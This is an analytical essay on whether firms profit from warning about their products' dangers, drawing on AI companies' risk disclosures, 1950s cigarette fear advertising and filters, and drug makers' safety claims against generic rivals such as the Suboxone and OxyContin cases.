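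The companies that did mention risks tended to mention familiar ones. Discrimination was the most common, mentioned by 41 of the top 100, followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35) and fraud and scams (29). Only four mentioned AI with abilities that could cause mass harm, and none mentioned a race between developers that sacrifices safety, though experts had rated both among the most severe risks. Across all the risks, the experts' severity ratings did not correlate with the number of companies that acknowledged each risk.

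Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported taking some precaution against AI risks but only 68 acknowledged any specific risk, so at least three described a precaution without naming a specific risk.

Acknowledging a risk takes one sentence in an annual report, yet most managers leave it out, which suggests they don't believe such sentences usually attract customers or raise the share price. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies which disclose AI risks get little credit for it and may invite criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal. This fits the airlines' behaviour and most of the experiments, in which warnings either put people off at first or had no immediate effect.

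The companies' silence has other possible explanations, though. Some may hardly use AI, and others may not have thought about its risks. The researchers may also have missed documents, although they asked 173 companies for corrections and received 16 replies. Most of the companies also use AI without selling it. A bank that warns that its software may discriminate against borrowers admits a possible fault in its own service without suggesting that it owns very powerful technology. Its silence is therefore weak evidence about firms whose warnings would suggest that.

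The 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose models, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, make a better comparison. They acknowledged about eight risks each, compared with an average of three across the whole top 100, so companies that sell AI do talk about its dangers more than other firms. But 11 of the 13 mentioned discrimination, and only two mentioned AI acting against human goals. If warnings about uncontrollable AI reliably sold models, these companies would probably give them more often.

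The comparison leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the two firms best known for warning about catastrophe, because neither had listed its shares when the researchers drew their sample in December 2025. Their customers and investors could reward warnings that other firms' customers and investors punish, but the usual effect of a danger warning gives no reason to assume this without evidence from the two firms' own sales and fundraising.

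## Cigarettes: fear advertising, filters and warning labels

In the early 1950s several American cigarette companies sold their brands by reminding people that smoking might make them ill. This was fear advertising, which promotes one brand by pointing to the harm that products of its type can do. It moved customers from brand to brand, but it also seems to have persuaded many people to smoke less or not at all.

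### Coughs, cancer and new brands

Cigarette makers had hinted at harm for decades. Chesterfield promised "not a cough in a carload", and Philip Morris offered relief to smokers who worried about their throats. When Lucky Strike told people to reach for a cigarette instead of a sweet, the candy makers replied that cigarettes would poison every organ of the body with nicotine. *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985) describes how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices US advertising, spent much of the 1940s trying to stop such claims. In 1950 the FTC found that moderate smoking did no appreciable harm to healthy people, so no brand could honestly claim to be less harmful than another.

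The FTC's timing was unfortunate, because in 1950 and 1952 researchers published careful studies showing that people with lung cancer were more likely than others to be smokers. In 1953 two of them and a colleague reported that cigarette tar could cause cancer in laboratory animals. The FTC's orders covered only named brands, so companies could launch new ones and make stronger claims about them. Lorillard, one of the smallest of the six big companies, introduced Kent in 1952 with a powerful filter and promised "real health protection". Liggett and Myers called its new L&M filter "just what the doctor ordered". Philip Morris claimed that its brand "takes the fear out of smoking".

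Cigarette sales per person fell by 2.8% in 1953 and by 6.1% in 1954. Over the next thirty years sales fell faster only in 1983, when the federal cigarette tax doubled. Calfee, an economist at the FTC, blames fear advertising for much of the slump, as the business press did at the time. He rejects the end of the Korean War and the recession of 1953–54 as explanations, because sales had not fallen after the much larger Second World War and had held up through worse recessions.

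The effect of the news about cancer is harder to separate from that of the advertising, because newspapers and magazines reported the studies at length. Calfee points out that much stronger evidence of harm came out in 1957 and 1964, when companies no longer ran fear advertising. Sales rose after the 1957 evidence and fell by only 3.5% in 1964. That supports his view, but people may react more to the first news of a danger than to later confirmation.

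### Why the smaller companies used fear

The two largest companies, American Tobacco and R. J. Reynolds, had 59% of the market between them in 1952. They avoided fear advertising altogether, even for their filter brands. The other four companies, with between 6% and 20% each, all used fear advertising.

A company that frightens smokers into quitting bears only part of the lost sales, because its competitors lose customers too. Suppose two companies, A and B, each sell $100 million of cigarettes a year. If only one runs a fear campaign, 10% of all smokers quit, and then 20% of the competitor's remaining customers switch to the company that ran the campaign. If both run campaigns, a further 10% of the remaining smokers quit, and switching between the companies cancels out. The table gives each company's sales in millions of dollars.

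| | B avoids fear | B uses fear |
|---|---|---|
| **A avoids fear** | A 100, B 100 | A 72, B 108 |
| **A uses fear** | A 108, B 72 | A 81, B 81 |

A and B each sell more by using fear, whatever the other does. But if both use it, each ends up with $81 million instead of $100 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both companies would be better off if they agreed not to use fear, provided that neither cheated.

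A fear campaign can help a small company and hurt a large one. Suppose instead that a campaign makes 5% of all smokers quit and attracts 2% of the other companies' remaining customers. A company with 6% of the original market would grow to about 7.5% of it, but a company with 30% would shrink slightly, to 29.8%. The small company gains because it has few customers to frighten away compared with the number it can win from its rivals. Calfee uses this difference to explain which companies used fear in their advertising, and the behaviour of all six companies fits his explanation.

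The small companies did less well than this arithmetic suggests. Only Brown and Williamson increased its sales in 1954. It had an established filter brand, Viceroy, and depended on filters more than any competitor did. Sales fell at the other three companies that used fear advertising, although they might have fallen further without it. Philip Morris once toned down its advertisements but returned to fear when its sales faltered.

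Reynolds may have gained more from the health scare than any of its competitors. It launched Winston in 1954, advertised its taste and simply that it had a filter, and soon had the most popular filter cigarette in the country. Its competitors had already paid to teach smokers that they needed a filter. But Reynolds also owned Camel, one of the five leading brands of ordinary short cigarettes, whose combined market share fell from over 90% in 1950 to 50% in 1955.

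### The Plaza Hotel meeting and the campaign of doubt

In December 1953 the heads of most of the large cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to agree on a response to research linking smoking to cancer. They asked John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, for help. Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024). In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which paid for research and drew attention to scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease.

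The companies kept up this campaign for decades. By the 1970s they were secretly paying social scientists and others to stir up controversy about the benefits of smoking, as *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* (2023) describes. They also ran a programme that supposedly helped parents stop their children from smoking. According to *Harmful Marketing* (2025), the programme was meant to persuade politicians that they need not regulate tobacco marketing, and was never intended to reach parents.

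For some months in 1954, cigarette companies jointly cast doubt on the danger of smoking while using fear of it to advertise their own brands. Philip Morris could offer to take the fear out of smoking without admitting that the fear was justified. Executives told Business Week in 1953 that they were afraid to discuss lung cancer because the public might connect the disease with their own brand. Several companies had also been secretly studying smoking and health for years. Their advertisements are therefore good evidence of what they thought would sell, but not of what they knew about the danger.

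### Who stopped the fear advertising

Calfee attributes the end of fear advertising largely to the FTC. In September 1954 the agency told the companies about new advertising guides, which it published a year later. The guides barred references to the throat, lungs, nerves or doctors, as well as claims about tar and nicotine without scientific proof. Calfee doubts that the FTC could have enforced all this in court, because the guides required companies to prove their claims true, while the law then required the agency to prove them false. But almost every advertisement already complied by the time the FTC published the guides. Sales recovered strongly in 1955, and advertisers went back to praising flavour.

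Solow (2001), in *Exorcising the Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, instead concludes from documents and an analysis of the advertisements that collusion among the companies, rather than the FTC's actions, ended fear advertising. In the payoff table, this agreement would move each company from $81 million back to $100 million.

The dates support Solow. Business Week reported in June 1954 that fear advertising was fading, six months after the executives met at the Plaza Hotel and about three months before the FTC approached the companies. However, companies can change course at the same time without a secret agreement. *Marketing Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (Pollay and Dewhirst, 2001) describes how market researchers and trade analysts warned the industry that explicit health claims kept the danger in smokers' minds. The analysts suggested implying health with pictures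 instead. Four companies whose market had just shrunk might each have taken that advice.

Collusion also does not easily explain why the companies continued to avoid fear advertising. Brown and Williamson had gained from it and was the last to give it up, so it had a good reason to break any agreement. The FTC's guides gave it a reason to comply. Events in 1966 suggest how much the FTC's support mattered. The industry then had its own code against advertising tar levels, which the FTC had also opposed. When the FTC changed its position, Lorillard immediately announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the code, and American Tobacco soon followed. Most likely, the companies stopped fear advertising largely by themselves in 1954, and the FTC then made it hard for any of them to start again.

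### Filters and the tar derby

The companies could no longer mention cancer, but smokers still worried about it and bought filter cigarettes. Time's *The Controversial Princess* reported in 1960 that filter cigarettes had grown from 1% of the market in 1952 to 50%. Americans had smoked a record 462.7 billion cigarettes the year before. In Time's view, the industry had recovered from the cancer scare and was turning the after-effects to its advantage.

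For several years the filters removed very little from the smoke. The companies could describe a filter's construction or the taste of the smoke, but not how much tar the filter removed, so they had little reason to make it remove much. Lorillard weakened Kent's filter when it began to sell the brand on taste. By 1957 a filtered Kent produced more tar and nicotine than Lorillard's unfiltered Old Gold, and Reynolds' filtered Winston produced more than its unfiltered Camel.

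That year Consumer Reports published measurements for each brand, Congress held hearings on filter advertising, and Reader's Digest ran two articles on which filters worked. Kent's sales rose from 300 million cigarettes a month to 3 billion within 90 days, according to a 1980 industry document quoted by Pollay and Dewhirst. The document adds that Kent had helped with the second article, which was “practically an ad for Kent”. For Lorillard, a trusted magazine was a cheaper and more believable way to frighten smokers than advertising.

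Companies then competed to advertise lower tar and nicotine figures, a contest known as the tar derby. Marlboro's advertisements claimed 22% less tar and 34% less nicotine. The sales-weighted average nicotine content of cigarettes fell from 2.76 milligrams in 1957 to 1.82 in 1959, although the FTC had decided a few years earlier that large reductions were technically impossible. Sales per person rose throughout. Smokers evidently found these figures much less alarming than talk of disease, perhaps because lower figures offered them a way to keep smoking.

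To win these customers, the companies raised their spending on advertising in selected media from just over $55 million in 1952 to about $150 million in 1959. Some of this money must have gone into taking customers from one another, which brought the industry as a whole no profit.

In December 1959 the FTC told the cigarette companies that it would treat any mention of low tar as a health claim and require proof that the cigarette was healthier. Nobody could provide this quickly, because lung cancer takes many years to develop. By February 1960 the companies had agreed to stop mentioning low tar in their advertising. Brown and Williamson, which had invested in low-tar brands, resisted before giving in. An advertising man quoted by Calfee compared the restriction to inventing a better mousetrap and being forbidden to mention “mice or traps”. The press expected Reynolds and American Tobacco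 to benefit, since they had never advertised tar levels. Calfee admits that he does not know why the FTC acted, so we cannot assume that the two companies arranged it.

Some manufacturers now let tar levels drift up again. Kent went from 14 milligrams of tar in 1961 to 19 in 1966.

### Whether filters protected anyone

Calfee thought the tar derby had saved lives. In *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986), he wrote that later studies of lung cancer found that death rates had fallen roughly in proportion to tar. This is central to his case against the FTC, because if the derby saved lives, a regulator that ended it would have caused more deaths.

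Later research has found much less benefit from filters. *The intractable cigarette 'filter problem'* (Harris, 2011) concludes that they have done little to protect smokers. A study it cites found that the switch to filters had mostly changed which type of lung cancer people developed. Smokers who get less nicotine from each puff tend to inhale more deeply, puff more often or smoke more cigarettes, and Philip Morris's head of research had noticed this by 1961. Filtered cigarettes also contained less tobacco, which may explain some of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to the filter. Kent's first filter contained asbestos, which may have added a danger.

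Harris doubts that the whole filter effort was a fraud from the start. He examined company documents from 1954 to 1965 and found that cigarette makers had hired Dow, DuPont and other chemical companies to develop a filter that worked. He found no direct evidence that executives or researchers in the 1950s seriously doubted they would succeed. By the mid-1960s they understood that the substances that harm smokers are largely the same as those that satisfy them. Philip Morris's analysts wrote in 1966 that “the illusion of filtration is as important as the fact of filtration”. A chemist at Reynolds found a way to make filters darken during smoking, which he expected to increase sales considerably while having little effect on the filter's efficiency.

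The FTC began testing cigarettes on smoking machines in 1967, and companies responded with filters that had tiny air holes. The holes diluted the smoke in the machine, but smokers often covered them with their fingers or lips without realising it, so the official measurements could understate what they inhaled. Pollay and Dewhirst, in *The dark side of marketing seemingly “Light” cigarettes* (2002), argue that the companies knew such brands were deceptive and intended them as an alternative to quitting. If so, companies profited most from the fear of cancer when they could offer a product that seemed safer and kept customers smoking.

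### What investors thought

In November 1953, Business Week noted that the shares of all five publicly traded cigarette companies had fallen sharply, while those of other tobacco companies had not. Three of the five were using fear advertising at the time, so investors do not seem to have expected these ads to offset the damage from the scare.

*The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* (Scheraga and Calfee, 1996) presents event studies covering six periods between 1950 and 1965.

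| Event | Cigarette companies' market value |
|---|---|
| Cancer scare of 1950 | Fell |
| Fear advertising of 1953–54 | Fell |
| End of fear advertising, as the FTC introduced its guides | Recovered, with large firms gaining more |
| FTC ban on tar and nicotine advertising, 1960 | Recovered, with large firms gaining more |
| British Royal College of Physicians' report, 1962 | Fell |
| US Surgeon General's report, 1964, and the label laws that followed | No significant change |

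Large firms probably gained most because appeals to fear and tar levels were their small competitors' most effective advertising. Once firms could no longer claim that one cigarette was less dangerous than another, a Camel smoker had less reason to switch brands. This is an example of raising rivals' costs, although the rule removed a way to compete rather than adding an expense.

The study supports Calfee's earlier account, but he was one of its two authors, so it is not an independent check. It also cannot separate the effect of ending fear advertising from that of the FTC's guides, because the two came at nearly the same time. Investors may have welcomed the end of fear advertising regardless of who brought it about.

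The lack of any reaction in 1964 is less surprising given that investors had had plenty of time to lower their expectations. The Surgeon General's committee had been at work since 1962, and the British doctors had already reached similar conclusions.

### The warning label as a defence

After the Surgeon General's report, the FTC proposed to require health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. In 1965 Congress passed a milder law. It required packets to carry a caution that smoking “may be hazardous to your health”, but stopped the FTC from making rules about cigarette advertising for four years. It also barred states and cities from regulating cigarette labels and advertising. In return for printing the mild caution, the companies avoided warnings in their advertisements until 1972.

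The label also helped cigarette companies in court. A smoker who fell ill after 1965 had seen the caution on every packet, so a company could argue that the smoker had known and accepted the risk. The companies' stronger argument was that federal law had settled what the warning should say and that no state court could punish them for failing to say more.

The US Supreme Court accepted part of this in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992). It ruled that the 1965 law did not block such lawsuits, but that the 1969 law replacing it did block claims that a company's later advertisements should have carried stronger warnings. Smokers could still sue companies for lying, breaking explicit promises or conspiring to hide the danger.

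The label therefore protected the tobacco companies less than it would have protected an honest company, because they had spent decades casting doubt on the danger, which exposed them to the claims that the Court had allowed. Still, the legal scholar Rabin (2008) judges that litigation did less to reduce smoking than public information, smoke-free air rules and taxes. Paying damages could even have advantages for the companies. Bulow and Klemperer (1998) argue that a settlement plan the companies negotiated in 1997 would in effect have helped them collude on higher prices, so that smokers would have borne much of the cost.

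### The broadcast ban and the law of 2009

In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 2 January 1971. Doron, in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979), calls the ban one of the neater examples of an industry using regulation for its own purposes. Broadcasters had been running anti-smoking messages since 1967, and cigarette sales per person had fallen by 6.8% over 1968 and 1969. Most of these messages ended when the cigarette advertisements did. Companies also no longer had to pay for expensive commercials to keep up with each other.

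Economists disagree about how much the companies gained. Tremblay and Tremblay, in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, argue that an advertising ban weakens competition, which raises prices and so reduces smoking. If so, the ban could have been good for both profits and public health. The share-price evidence is unsettled. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, examined the broadcast ban and got results that conflicted with an earlier study. Wooster and Gallet (2005), in *Settling the Smoke*, studied 23 regulatory events between 1964 and 1971 and estimated that anti-smoking policies as a whole cost the industry about $1.5 billion. A company may well support one rule that benefits it while losing money from regulation overall.

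Philip Morris openly supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco, while Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. Philip Morris sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States, mostly under the Marlboro name, and opponents nicknamed the law the “Marlboro Monopoly Act”. The law restricted advertising and required official permission for most new products, both of which make it harder to take customers from the leading brand. In 1953, a small company could launch a new cigarette without the government's approval and frighten Camel smokers into trying it.

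Philip Morris had other reasons to want a regulator. The law would provide settled rules and a way to get official approval for claims that a product was less harmful. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* (2013), Philip Morris and Reynolds had already worked to influence an FDA-commissioned expert report on less harmful tobacco products, and were satisfied with the result. They then looked for ways to use its principles to advance their own regulatory goals. This history makes it hard to see the 2009 decision as a sudden change of heart, but it does not show that the law was bad for smokers.

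Philip Morris International, a separate company since 2008, is again selling a remedy for the dangers of cigarettes. It says that cigarettes cause serious disease, and advises smokers to quit or, failing that, to switch to its smoke-free products, such as heated tobacco and nicotine pouches. In January 2025 the FDA authorised the sale of its ZYN pouches in the United States, and that year smoke-free products brought in about two-fifths of the company's revenue. Its case is better than Kent's, because these products burn no tobacco and a regulator has examined the evidence for some of them. The company still sells cigarettes in many countries, so it profits from both cigarettes and the alternatives it recommends to smokers.

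### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI companies face the same conflict between one firm's interest and its industry's. When Altman accused Anthropic of “fear-based marketing”, he was in effect comparing it to Lorillard, which frightened people about cigarettes in general to sell Kent. The cigarette companies' record suggests that a lab with a small market share has the most to gain from frightening people, and that this incentive should weaken as the lab grows. Fear advertising is therefore a weaker explanation for a lab that keeps warning after it becomes the market leader.

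Smokers could not measure tar themselves, so they bought filter cigarettes that looked protective, and companies learned to do well on the official test without making smoking much safer. Businesses that choose an AI model because its maker seems careful are in a similar position unless someone independent can test the model. Even then, a lab might learn to pass the test without making the model much safer.

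But the cigarette companies collectively denied the harm. They worked together to cast doubt on the evidence and hinted at danger only when competing with one another. The leaders of three competing frontier labs did nearly the opposite in 2023, when they signed a joint statement that AI might cause human extinction. If the labs had followed the example of the Plaza Hotel meeting, they would have paid for research that questioned whether AI was dangerous.

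The cigarette case also cannot show whether danger makes a product look powerful, because smokers had no use for a cigarette's ability to cause cancer. The sales slump of 1953 and 1954 is therefore good evidence of how buyers respond to a danger that offers them nothing, but much weaker evidence of how they respond to one that comes from a useful ability, such as an AI model's skill at hacking.

Cigarette makers also promised that a filter would protect the person who bought it. A company that switches to a more careful AI lab may protect itself from leaked data or an unreliable agent, but not from a catastrophe caused by another lab's model. Fear of extinction is therefore a poor reason to change suppliers, and a lab that wanted to copy Kent's success would do better to warn customers about smaller dangers they could avoid by buying its product.

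## Medicines: safety claims used to keep out generic rivals

A cigarette company that frightened smokers risked losing them altogether. A drug company risks much less by warning about an old medicine after it has moved most of its patients to a newer one, because generic competitors will soon take the old medicine's sales anyway. Such a warning is aimed mainly at the government, which decides whether those competitors may sell copies.

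### How a danger protects sales

A generic is a cheaper copy of a medicine that a rival sells once patents and other legal protection have ended. Since 1984, US law has let generic makers skip most of the clinical trials required of the original if the copy has the same active ingredient and delivers it to the body in the same way. Pharmacists may then substitute the generic when a doctor prescribes the brand, and in some states they must. Generics typically take more than 80% of a brand's sales within six months, often at a discount of 85% or more, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2019). At that rate, a medicine that earned $700 million a year would soon lose $560 million of it.

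A company that expects generic competition gains if the FDA agrees that its old product was too dangerous to sell, because the FDA cannot approve a copy of a medicine that its maker withdrew for reasons of safety or effectiveness. The maker chooses when to withdraw the medicine and what reason to give, but the FDA decides whether to accept that reason.

A brand-name company can also withhold samples of its medicine. A generic company has to test its copy against the original, which usually takes a few thousand pills. It can normally buy them from a wholesaler, but the FDA allows some dangerous medicines onto the market only if the brand-name company controls who receives them. That company can then refuse to supply a generic rival and blame the safety rules.

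Criticising its own product does not reduce a company's sales shortly before generics arrive, but people tend to believe the criticism because they assume it does. We can also learn little about this case from the experiments on side-effect warnings, because they measured customers' opinions and purchases rather than a regulator's actions.

### Suboxone: tablets, film and children

Suboxone treats opioid addiction. Its active ingredient, buprenorphine, is itself an opioid and can stop a small child's breathing. Reckitt Benckiser, a British consumer goods company, won approval to sell Suboxone tablets in the United States in 2002, through a subsidiary later renamed Indivior. By 2009 the tablets were earning more than $700 million a year. Their seven years of protection from generics ended that October.

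The company had already applied to sell Suboxone as a film that dissolves under the tongue, which it launched in September 2010. The film contains the same active ingredients as the tablets, and the FTC considers any differences between them clinically insignificant. But pharmacists could not give patients a generic tablet when a doctor had prescribed the film. The company told doctors that the film was safer around children because each strip came in its own sealed pouch, whereas the tablets came in a child-resistant bottle. It also raised the price of the tablets and sold the film for less, although it cost more to make.

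By September 2012 the film had 70% of the Suboxone market, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. On 18 September the company told the FDA that it would stop selling the tablets within six months because of the danger to children. A week later it asked the FDA to refuse any buprenorphine treatment for addiction that lacked single-dose, child-resistant packaging and an education campaign about the danger to children. It also asked the FDA not to approve any generic Suboxone until the agency had decided whether the company was withdrawing the tablets for safety reasons. In its announcement, which BioSpace published as *Reckitt Benckiser Plc Attacked Over Plan to Stop Making Suboxone* (2012), the company called the measures "national public health safeguards".

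The danger to children was real. The FDA estimated that children under six made about 1,900 emergency visits in 2010 after swallowing buprenorphine. A study the company commissioned found that accidental exposures were 7.8 times as frequent with Suboxone-type tablets as with the film.

The FDA refused the company's petition on 22 February 2013, in a letter later attached to the FTC's *Petition of the Federal Trade Commission for an Order* (2014). The agency pointed out that the study had not tested whether packaging or education caused the difference, as the company had admitted in its petition. Exposures had begun to fall in 2011, soon after the FDA required stronger warnings about children, so the warnings may have helped.

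The FDA also checked whether the proposed packaging would have prevented the accidents. Single-dose packs help most when a child would otherwise open a bottle and swallow several tablets, but 112 of the 131 case reports that gave a quantity involved no more than one tablet or strip. The packs might still make it harder for a child to reach the first dose, so the FDA referred the question to the agency that sets packaging standards. It did not think the evidence justified keeping generics off the market.

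The company's own conduct weakened its case further. It received the first report of a child's death in June 2010, kept selling bottled tablets for more than two years, and was still shipping them five months after asking the FDA to keep rivals' versions off the market. On 30 August 2012 it told the FDA that its safety programme was working as planned and needed no changes, and 19 days later it announced that the tablets were too risky to keep selling. Its best defence was that a new study had only just arrived, with a summary dated 14 September, but the FDA found that the study added little to what was already known. The FDA also wrote that the timing "cannot be ignored". The company had information about when generics might arrive, because the FDA had been trying to get it to join their makers in a shared safety programme.

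The FDA approved two generic versions of the tablets on the day it refused the petition. It also asked the FTC to look into possible anticompetitive conduct. In June it ruled that the company had not withdrawn the tablets for safety reasons (FDA, *Determination That SUBOXONE (Buprenorphine Hydrochloride and Naloxone Hydrochloride) Sublingual Tablets*, 2013).

When the generics went on sale in March 2013, 85% of Suboxone prescriptions were already for the film. If a prescription for either form was worth the same to the company, losing all the remaining tablet prescriptions would cost it 15% of its sales. On sales of $700 million, that is $105 million, compared with $560 million if generics had taken 80% of the whole market. The company therefore probably earned more by using the safety claim to persuade doctors to switch than by using it to delay the FDA, though the higher price of the tablets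 must also have encouraged switching.

### What the Suboxone settlements established

In July 2019 Reckitt Benckiser Group agreed to pay $1.4 billion, according to the Justice Department. This included $647 million in forfeited proceeds, $700 million to settle civil claims by federal and state governments, and $50 million to settle with the FTC. Reckitt did not plead guilty, and the civil settlement did not determine whether it was liable. In a separate indictment of Indivior, prosecutors alleged that its executives knew the main reason for withdrawing the tablets was to delay generics.

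In July 2020 Indivior Solutions, the company in the Indivior group that employed the sales staff, pleaded guilty to a narrower offence, making false statements about health care, according to the Justice Department's *Indivior Solutions Pleads Guilty To Felony Charge*. In October 2012 it had sent false data to Massachusetts' Medicaid programme, which pays for the care of people with low incomes. The data showed the film with a lower rate of accidental exposure among the state's children than any other buprenorphine medicine. The programme soon agreed to provide the film to patients with young children. The Indivior companies agreed to pay $600 million in total, and their former chief executive, Shaun Thaxter, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

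Indivior settled the remaining competition lawsuits in 2023 for $102.5 million to states, $30 million to health plans and $385 million to drug wholesalers, according to Reuters' *Indivior to pay $385 million to end final Suboxone monopoly lawsuits*. Together with the earlier settlements, the total is about $2.5 billion, or roughly three and a half years of Suboxone sales at their 2009 level. But much of this money settled claims about other conduct, such as promoting the medicine to careless prescribers. The company also kept selling the film for years, so these figures cannot show whether the strategy lost money.

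Patients recovered much less. The FTC sent out about 52,000 payments in 2021, averaging roughly $1,100 each. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wanted the agency to accuse the company of deception as well as monopolisation. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), he argued that false safety claims put honest rivals at a disadvantage, so a regulator should treat them as a threat to competition as well as to customers.

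### OxyContin: a real danger and a convenient date

OxyContin is a painkiller that releases an opioid, oxycodone, over many hours. People who crushed the original tablets could snort or inject the whole dose at once, and many became addicted or died. Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, played down this danger for years. In 2007 an affiliated company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction and abuse.

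In April 2010 the FDA approved a new version of OxyContin that is harder to crush and turns into a thick gel in water. That August, Purdue told the agency that it had stopped shipping the original, which it had sold for well over a decade. In March 2013 it asked the FDA to withdraw approval of the original, arguing that no warning label or safety programme could make the benefits outweigh the risks.

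The FDA largely agreed. In April 2013 it ruled that Purdue had withdrawn the original for reasons of safety or effectiveness, and that the agency would accept no generic copies. The FDA's *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013) explains that both versions relieved pain equally well, but the original was easier to abuse by some routes, so its benefits no longer outweighed its risks. *“Opioid Spring” Blossoms* (Karst, 2013) points out that the ruling came on the day a key patent on the original was due to expire. Purdue had newer patents on the replacement, but without the ruling, generic makers might soon have been selling crushable copies of the original at a fraction of the price.

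The ruling protected Purdue from competition, but the FDA checked the evidence first. It reviewed laboratory tests of how well the tablets resisted crushing and dissolving, and a study in which recreational users who snorted finely crushed tablets liked the new version less. The FDA was more cautious about whether actual abuse had fallen, writing that the early studies "suggest, but do not confirm" a reduction in snorting and injecting.

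Purdue had argued for a much easier test in its *Citizen Petition* (2012). The FDA would need to find only that the company intended the replacement to have a better balance of benefit and risk, and had withdrawn the original for that reason. That rule would let any company block generics by making a well-meant change to its product shortly before a patent ran out, whether or not the change worked.

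The painkiller Opana ER shows why results matter more than intentions. Its maker, Endo, also replaced its tablets with a version meant to resist crushing and claimed that the original was unsafe. The FDA rejected the claim in its *Determination That OPANA ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013), and generic copies of the original stayed on sale. The new tablets turned out to be fairly easy to prepare for injection. Users injected them and shared needles during a 2015 HIV outbreak in Indiana, and in 2017 the FDA asked Endo to take them off the market.

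However, Endo's case also differed from Purdue's because generics of Opana ER were already on sale, so agreeing with Endo would have meant removing several products from the market. *FDA Finalizes Decision Permitting Sale*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, suggests that this could have led the FDA to apply a higher standard, although the agency did not give it as a reason.

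### Whether the new OxyContin saved lives

The new tablets seem to have made OxyContin less popular among people who abused it. In 2012 Theodore Cicero and colleagues published a survey of more than 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. Twenty-one months after the change, the share who named OxyContin as their main drug had fallen from 35.6% to 12.8%, but heroin use had nearly doubled. Two-thirds of a smaller group interviewed in more depth said they had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

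People in treatment may differ from other drug users, so the economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018) looked for the same pattern in national death records. They compared US states by how many people had misused OxyContin before 2010. Heroin deaths rose faster in the states with more misuse, as would be expected if the new tablets pushed people toward heroin. The study found much less evidence that total overdose deaths fell.

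William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) used a different method and reached a bleaker conclusion, estimating that each death the new tablets prevented from prescription opioids was replaced by a death from heroin. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, when the tablets arrived, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. They rose more where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to obtain.

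Heroin was also becoming more available in these years, and from about 2013 dealers increasingly mixed it with fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, which makes it hard to tell exactly how many deaths the new tablets caused. But results from two methods with different weaknesses both indicate that many users switched, so the new tablets probably did not reduce deaths by much in the first few years.

These findings weaken any claim that saving lives justified Purdue's profits, but they do not show that the FDA was wrong to block generics in 2013. Many users had already moved to heroin by then, and the return of cheap, crushable tablets would not necessarily have drawn them back. It might instead have given new users an easy way to start.

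### Thalidomide, lenalidomide and the refusal to sell samples

Nobody disputes the danger of thalidomide. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often with missing or shortened limbs. In 1998 the FDA approved the drug for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that its maker, Celgene, controlled every step of its distribution. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and pharmacists could dispense only a few weeks' supply at a time.

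Celgene adopted similar controls for lenalidomide, a close chemical relative of thalidomide. The FDA approved lenalidomide in 2005, and it became a leading treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Celgene sold it as Revlimid, which brought in more than $9 billion in 2018. A congressional investigation later found that the price had risen from about $215 a pill at launch to $719.

The controls also prevented generic makers from buying the capsules from wholesalers. Mylan, a generic company, sued Celgene in 2014, alleging that Celgene had refused for years to sell it samples of either medicine even though the FDA had accepted Mylan's safety plans for the tests. Celgene replied that it had no duty to help a competitor. Its more sympathetic argument was that people might blame Celgene if a volunteer in Mylan's tests became pregnant.

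Celgene could have addressed the safety concern and still supplied Mylan with the capsules. Mylan needed them for a short, medically supervised study, which it could restrict to volunteers who were unable to become pregnant. Those volunteers would have been much easier to protect than the thousands of patients who took the medicine at home. The companies settled in 2019, so no court made a final ruling on whether Celgene had broken the law.

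Celgene had also patented parts of the safety programme, so a generic maker that had to run a similar programme risked a patent lawsuit. The US patent office later decided that key claims in two of these patents were too obvious to patent, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2019.

A 2007 law had already forbidden companies to use such safety programmes to block or delay generics, but it gave generic makers no simple way to enforce the ban. Congress provided one in December 2019 with the CREATES Act. A company now generally has 31 days from a request to sell a generic maker enough samples on reasonable commercial terms. If it does not, the generic maker can sue, and a court can order the sale and impose a penalty of up to the company's revenue from the medicine during the delay.

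For a medicine under restricted distribution, the Act requires the generic maker to first satisfy the FDA that its tests will protect people about as well as the original programme does. The company that supplies the samples is not liable if the generic maker then fails to follow the safeguards. These rules keep patients protected and remove Celgene's best argument for refusing to supply samples.

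It is hard to say how much Celgene earned from the refusals, because ordinary patents also protected Revlimid. Settlements of lawsuits over those patents limited sales of generic lenalidomide until January 2026, so generics might not have arrived much sooner even if Celgene had handed over the samples at once.

### Does the remedy fit the danger?

The danger was real in all these cases, so checking whether a company invented it would miss most of the problem. It is more useful to check whether the remedy the company proposes fits that danger or only serves the company's interest.

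| Medicine | Danger | What the company wanted | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboxone | Children swallowed it by accident | No generic tablets without single-dose packs | Poor, because most recorded cases involved one dose or less |
| OxyContin | People crushed it to snort or inject | No more crushable tablets from anyone | Good for crushing, but poor for addiction in general |
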